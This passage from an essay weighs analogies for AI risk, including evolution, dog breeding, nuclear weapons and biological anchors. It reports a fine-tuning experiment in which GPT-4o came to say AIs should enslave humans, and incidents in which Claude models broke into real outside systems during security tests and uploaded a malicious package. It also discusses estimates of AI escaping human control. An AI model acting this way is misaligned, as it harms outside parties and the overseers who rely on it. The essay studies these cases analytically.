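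*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* develops the idea with dogs. Over some ten thousand years alongside people, dogs acquired lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprompted. Even so, a superintelligent dog might replace humanity with owners it liked better. The essay combines breeding with within-lifetime learning, since each captures something that the other misses:

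| Process | What it adjusts | Who chooses what it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | genes | nobody |
| Selective breeding | genes | the breeder |
| Within-lifetime learning | connections in the brain | mostly inborn drives |
| AI training | numbers in the network | developers |

A member of MIRI's staff used tigers to defend the older analogy. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection never acted on how visible they are to people. Similarly, breeders got the pugs they wanted, but with unwanted breathing problems. Developers can choose what to reward, but a network may also change in ways nobody is measuring. This seems a good reply to anyone who thinks control over rewards is enough, but it gives no reason to expect the unmeasured changes to be dangerous.

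Much of this disagreement is about what in AI corresponds to evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares compare evolution to gradient descent. Byrnes compares gradient descent to learning within a lifetime, and thinks the counterpart of evolution, if there is one, is researchers searching for better designs. On his view, human evolution gives no direct evidence about what gradient descent does to a network's goals, though it could still be a warning to designers, as in his story of Ev.

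The philosopher William MacAskill used several of these differences against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argued that developers are trying to make AIs that pursue their intended goals in new environments, whereas evolution had no comparable aim for creatures and fitness. Developers can also test an AI in a wide range of situations, partly inspect its workings, and train it away from wanting power. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, answered that the book uses evolution only to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated. The book's case for near-certain disaster needs further premises, such as that some complications are hard to spot or fix and that others emerge only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built new AIs. Gillen's reading makes the argument easier to defend, but it also means that the evolution analogy provides little of the support for the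 book's conclusion.

### Goals in trained models

Experiments on neural networks can test some of this without analogy. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. When they changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the wider misalignment did not appear.

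The experiment shows that gradient descent can change far more than the behaviour it rewards, which is evidence against expecting developers to get exactly what they train for. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces hostile goals, because the researchers chose harmful examples on purpose. They also found the problem by asking simple questions, and a change of context prevented it. The result also doesn't clearly support the analogy with within-lifetime learning because, as *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* remarks, people don't typically undergo such wild swings in personality because of recent rewards.

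*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) provides evidence from more capable models. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

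These incidents fit the modest conclusion that good behaviour in training may not carry over to situations with new options, but they fit the stronger story less well. The models were acting on false information and pursuing tasks people had given them, not some strange goal of their own. Four cases also can't show how often such behaviour occurs. Pope could add that Anthropic found the failures and can train against them. Soares could answer that a more capable system might prevent anyone from doing so.

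### Sudden gains in trained models

Pope did not rule out sudden progress, and he named two ways it could happen that are specific to AI. AIs might contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. Or they might gather new training data for themselves, which he considers riskier because a model's values depend heavily on its data. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, and thought people could study it experimentally as it happened. He also listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. But advances that people made on fairly weak models are limited evidence about those that AIs will make on much stronger models.

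Mowshowitz and MacAskill disagree about how much AI would speed up research, but neither view needs evolution as a premise. Mowshowitz doubts that the process would be gentle. If AI could do the work of human researchers at machine speed and in many copies, he would expect research to go orders of magnitude faster. MacAskill's best guess, given in a response to *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, is that full automation of AI research would bring three to five years of progress in one year. He gives much larger explosions a probability of 10% to 20%.

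AI capabilities have so far improved quickly but fairly steadily. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, and reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was above the earlier trend and five points higher than the previous record. That gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate, far smaller than the 100,000-fold change in Pope's account of culture. However, an index of benchmarks might miss a new kind of ability, and steady progress so far doesn't rule out a sudden jump later.

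Google DeepMind's statements bear more directly on Pope's first route. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The October figures suggest that AI can write most of a laboratory's code without causing a sudden jump in progress. They can't show what happens once AIs contribute more to the research than people do, which is when Pope expected the upturn. Kavukcuoglu's remark may mean that the effect has begun to grow, but he gave no measurement to compare with October's.

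## What nuclear weapons and other precedents can tell us about AI

People who expect a sudden breakthrough in AI often point to nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to atoms as a source of power was talking "moonshine". That autumn the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. If some element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, each reaction could set off two more, and a large enough lump would release energy on an industrial scale or explode. Stuart Russell tells this story in his book on AI and, according to Human Journey's *Human Compatible*, concludes that it isn't safe to think general AI is impossible or very far off.

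### What Rutherford got wrong

Rutherford was more careful than the story suggests. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as dismissing atomic power "with the means at present at our disposal". He was referring to a new machine at his laboratory that fired protons at lithium. Only a tiny fraction of the protons hit a nucleus, so the machine used far more energy than it released, and he was right that nobody would get power that way. Newspapers dropped the qualification. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. According to *Moonshine in Rutherford's brain* (2011), the historian John Jenkin thinks Rutherford saw the possibility of a terrible weapon and played it down on purpose, in which case his dismissal wasn't a failed forecast.

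Szilard's idea was also incomplete, because he knew of no element that could sustain a chain reaction. The design in his 1934 patent application relied on beryllium, carbon and particles that nobody had observed, and it would not have worked. Chemists discovered the fission of uranium only at the end of 1938. Even if the idea came to him in a moment, the first bomb did not explode until July 1945, almost twelve years later.

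People remember Rutherford's remark because it proved so wrong. Badash and colleagues describe four decades of speculation before fission, much of which expected too much of atomic energy. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether radium would light bicycle lamps, and newspapers soon calculated how little of it would drive a car around the world. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might be waiting for a detonator. Rutherford's mistake shows that an expert's dismissal doesn't rule out a breakthrough, but estimating how often such dismissals are wrong would also require counting the ones that were right.

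*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses a later episode. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi what he thought of chain reactions, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Asked to explain, Fermi said he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it, and Fermi reconsidered. The essay's moral is that even a great expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change. It explicitly rejects the idea that every remote possibility deserves worry. The exchange took place in 1939, after the discovery of fission, when Szilard had a specific experiment to propose, so it is a better example of taking new evidence seriously than of foreseeing a technology from first principles.

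### The calculation at Los Alamos

During World War II, Edward Teller worried that a fission bomb might start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. When nitrogen nuclei in hot air fuse, they release energy that heats the air around them. But hot electrons radiate energy away, and the air is too transparent to hold it. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than radiation cools it.

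A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, found that energy losses always exceed the gains. Where the scientists were unsure, for instance about how readily nitrogen nuclei react, they chose the more dangerous assumption. On those assumptions, losses were only about 1.6 times gains just beyond about 100 billion degrees, though no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that point. They ended by asking for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

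The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports a proposal by Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The name comes from Arthur Compton, who said in 1959 that he approved the first nuclear test after calculating odds of catastrophe slightly below one in three million. Other accounts of that interview give three in a million. Tegmark's own estimate of the constant for a highly advanced AI was 90%.

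The Los Alamos scientists could use physics to list the reactions that might occur in air and put an upper limit on each, and those limits also held for bombs that nobody had built. AI developers have no comparable theory to predict which goals a network will have after training, or to set limits on what a more capable one could do. Tegmark and his students instead measured how often weaker language models could supervise stronger ones in simple games, and extrapolated. The 90% figure is therefore only as good as another analogy, the assumption that controlling a superintelligence resembles those games.

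Other estimates rest on even less formal reasoning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave his personal view that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%. This may be a sensible judgement, but it is closer to Fermi's 10% than to an energy-balance calculation. Tegmark's proposal could still help, because companies that had to publish a number would also have to publish the assumptions behind it, and outsiders could then challenge those assumptions.

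### Lessons for policy

Nuclear history is also a source of ideas for governing AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on it. They deal with four problems: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Critics usually object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. Hatz replies that much of this work uses the comparison in ways that don't require the two to be closely alike:

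- **Concepts.** Theories of deterrence give people a vocabulary for describing rivalry over AI, including how it differs from the Cold War. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt.
- **Warnings.** Past failures suggest what to avoid. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing an attempt to preserve American dominance.
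- **Imagination.** Governments once seriously discussed giving up control of the most powerful weapon in the world, so nobody need dismiss equally radical proposals for AI as unthinkable.

This is a good defence of studying the history, but it probably goes too far on warnings. The Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if rival states would react to an unequal AI agreement for the same reasons the Soviet Union did. That seems likely, since those reasons concerned power rather than uranium, but somebody still has to argue for the similarity. The third use needs the least similarity and also proves the least, namely that governments discussed international control and it failed.

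A proposal to copy an institution needs a much closer match between the two cases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons, and OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might eventually need something like it. Inspection works because every nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and give off radiation. Advanced AI similarly requires large numbers of specialized chips, which few companies can make. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are easier to hide. A larger difference is that a finished model, unlike a bomb, can be copied. Anyone who steals its weights, the numbers that training produced, can make as many copies as they like. They still need chips to run the copies, though far fewer than training required.

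Critics also point to political differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. And after Hiroshima nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do, but there is no such agreement about AI. This last point is weaker than it looks, because agreement about the bomb did not quickly lead to international control. The Baruch Plan came less than a year after Hiroshima and failed, and the IAEA began work only in 1957. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible when both superpowers were vulnerable and both gained from stopping other countries from getting the bomb. If so, international control may depend less on a shock like Hiroshima than on rival powers having a shared interest in it.

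Two of the works that Hatz reviews address verification by focusing on hardware. Baker concluded in 2023, from the record of nuclear inspections, that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one, provided that inspectors focus on chips and researchers develop the methods early. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that chips give governments leverage that data and algorithms don't, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. They accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that leaked weights could undermine the whole scheme. They borrow the idea of controlling a scarce input, which is more modest than claiming that AI needs its own IAEA.

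But counting chips doesn't reveal what a model can do. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors once measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

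At the end of 2026, no international body has the power to inspect AI chips or training runs. Nuclear arms control has itself weakened. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February. Fujimoto and Benz still defend the nuclear model for military AI, but think it may be too early for formal agreements. They suggest governments could begin with confidence-building measures, such as openness about military research.

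Some other comparisons are even looser. Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI often assume that the work would stay secret, but Soviet spies learned key ideas from Los Alamos. The philosopher Toby Ord infers from this that a leading AI project would have little time for safety work before rivals caught up. Scholars mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race because AI has many civilian uses, though they apply the term to military AI. Supporters of an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) want a trusted summary of the science, and the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. But AI researchers disagree about the main risks, while climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet.

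### Forecasting from biology

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, using several "biological anchors", and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. The main ones were:

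| Anchor | What it estimates | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what one brain performs while growing up | about 10²⁴ |
| Brain | training a network that does about as much per second as a brain | roughly 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ |
| Evolution | what all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | about 10⁴¹ |

Cotra calculated the lifetime figure by multiplying the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ calculations a second by the roughly one billion seconds a 32-year-old has lived. The brain anchor covers a wide range because nobody knows how long a network must act before it gets feedback on its performance, and slower feedback means training takes more computation. Cotra gave this anchor the most weight. She put the median date at around 2050, after allowing for cheaper hardware, better algorithms and growing budgets.

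Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that machines and brains use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. As a precedent, he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, when Moravec expected supercomputers to match the brain's processing speed. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure before 2010, but human-level AI didn't follow.

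Cotra's original median of 2050 now looks late, although she was right to treat computation as a main driver of progress. Training runs passed the lifetime figure in 2022 without producing transformative AI, and that same year she moved her median to 2040. By late 2026 AI has proved major theorems and writes most of the code at leading laboratories, although the largest training runs are, as far as outsiders know, still far below 10³⁰. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, then either the brain anchor was much too high or algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed, and both would support Yudkowsky's complaint. The evolution anchor matters least here because it was mainly a high estimate, and Pope's objections to treating selection as a model of training apply to it too.

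Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, uses "anchors" more loosely, to mean reference points for predicting how future AI might behave. He recommends using several, including current systems, humans and thought experiments about ideal optimizers.

### Reference class tennis

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate the chance of a new outcome. AI has many candidate reference classes, so two people can play "reference class tennis", answering each other's class with a different one indefinitely.

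The economist Robin Hanson compares AI to past transitions between modes of economic growth. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled every quarter of a million years or so under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The move to farming therefore multiplied the growth rate by about 280, and the move to industry by about 60. If AI brings another transition of similar size, the economy would double in somewhere between three weeks and three months. Someone else might instead compare AI to the arrival of a new species, as in Russell's gorilla problem, and forecast that the less capable species will lose control of its future.

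Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology". Electric motors took decades to raise productivity because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy just as gradually, giving institutions time to adapt.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI's risks to those of nuclear weapons, its economic effects to the Industrial Revolution, and its spread to that of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. Makrehchi also argues that history contains no true singularity, since societies eventually absorbed every past upheaval, from the printing press to the Black Death. This record offers some reassurance, but less than it seems to, because we could not be looking back on it if one of those upheavals had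 ended civilization.

None of the three classes can settle the question by its record alone. Hanson's argument rests on two transitions, and the gorilla problem rests on one. There are many more past technologies, but people disagree about whether AI belongs with them. It helps to ask why each class behaved as it did. Electrification was slow because people had to rebuild factories. AI reaches people through devices they already own, and Makrehchi finds that it is being adopted faster than earlier computing technologies were. But hospitals and courts still have to decide what they will let it do. The answer may therefore differ between writing software, which faces fewer such barriers, and practising medicine.

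Makrehchi also suggests tests that could distinguish gradual change from a real break, including whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight and whether harm grows faster than oversight. On the first test, Google DeepMind's October figures fit the gradual picture so far, because people still steered or contributed to most code changes. Unlike arguments over how to classify AI, these tests could give different results next year.

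### Choosing analogies by their conclusions

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that people should mostly stop using analogies as arguments about AI risk. He accused those who worry about AI of choosing analogies for the images they evoke. For example, Cotra had relayed a comparison between training AI and raising a baby chimpanzee that might tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why the animal shouldn't be a golden retriever. He made the same complaint about the evolution analogy, since AI training could instead be compared to learning within a lifetime, which is less alarming. He said the same people readily find flaws in comparisons of AI to a toaster or Google Maps. He agreed that those comparisons are bad, but wanted people to examine the frightening ones just as rigorously.

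One commenter replied that nobody accepts every analogy, and that rejecting a bad one is not bias. The chimpanzee analogy was also meant to answer people who assume that kind treatment will be enough to produce a kind AI. Barnett accepted that it shows misalignment is possible, but saw no reason to think it shows misalignment is likely. He seems right about that, and his charge of bias also applies to optimists, who could pick the retriever analogy for equally poor reasons.

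Barnett's alternative was to argue directly about how AI works. He expected incremental progress, with people deliberately shaping AIs to fill human roles, and called this a simple extension of existing trends. Another commenter objected that this was no safer than arguing by analogy. Barnett had offered no detailed model or concrete predictions, and choosing which trends to extend, and how far, takes as much judgement as choosing a precedent. An analogy at least makes the comparison explicit, so others can criticise it. The same problem affects people who say that superintelligence will be unlike anything before it. They may be right, but if they use that answer to dismiss every precedent, no historical evidence could ever count against them.

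A third commenter proposed pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining why one fits better. For the chimpanzee and the retriever, the explanation would have to start from selective breeding, and the question would become whether AI training does what dog breeders did.
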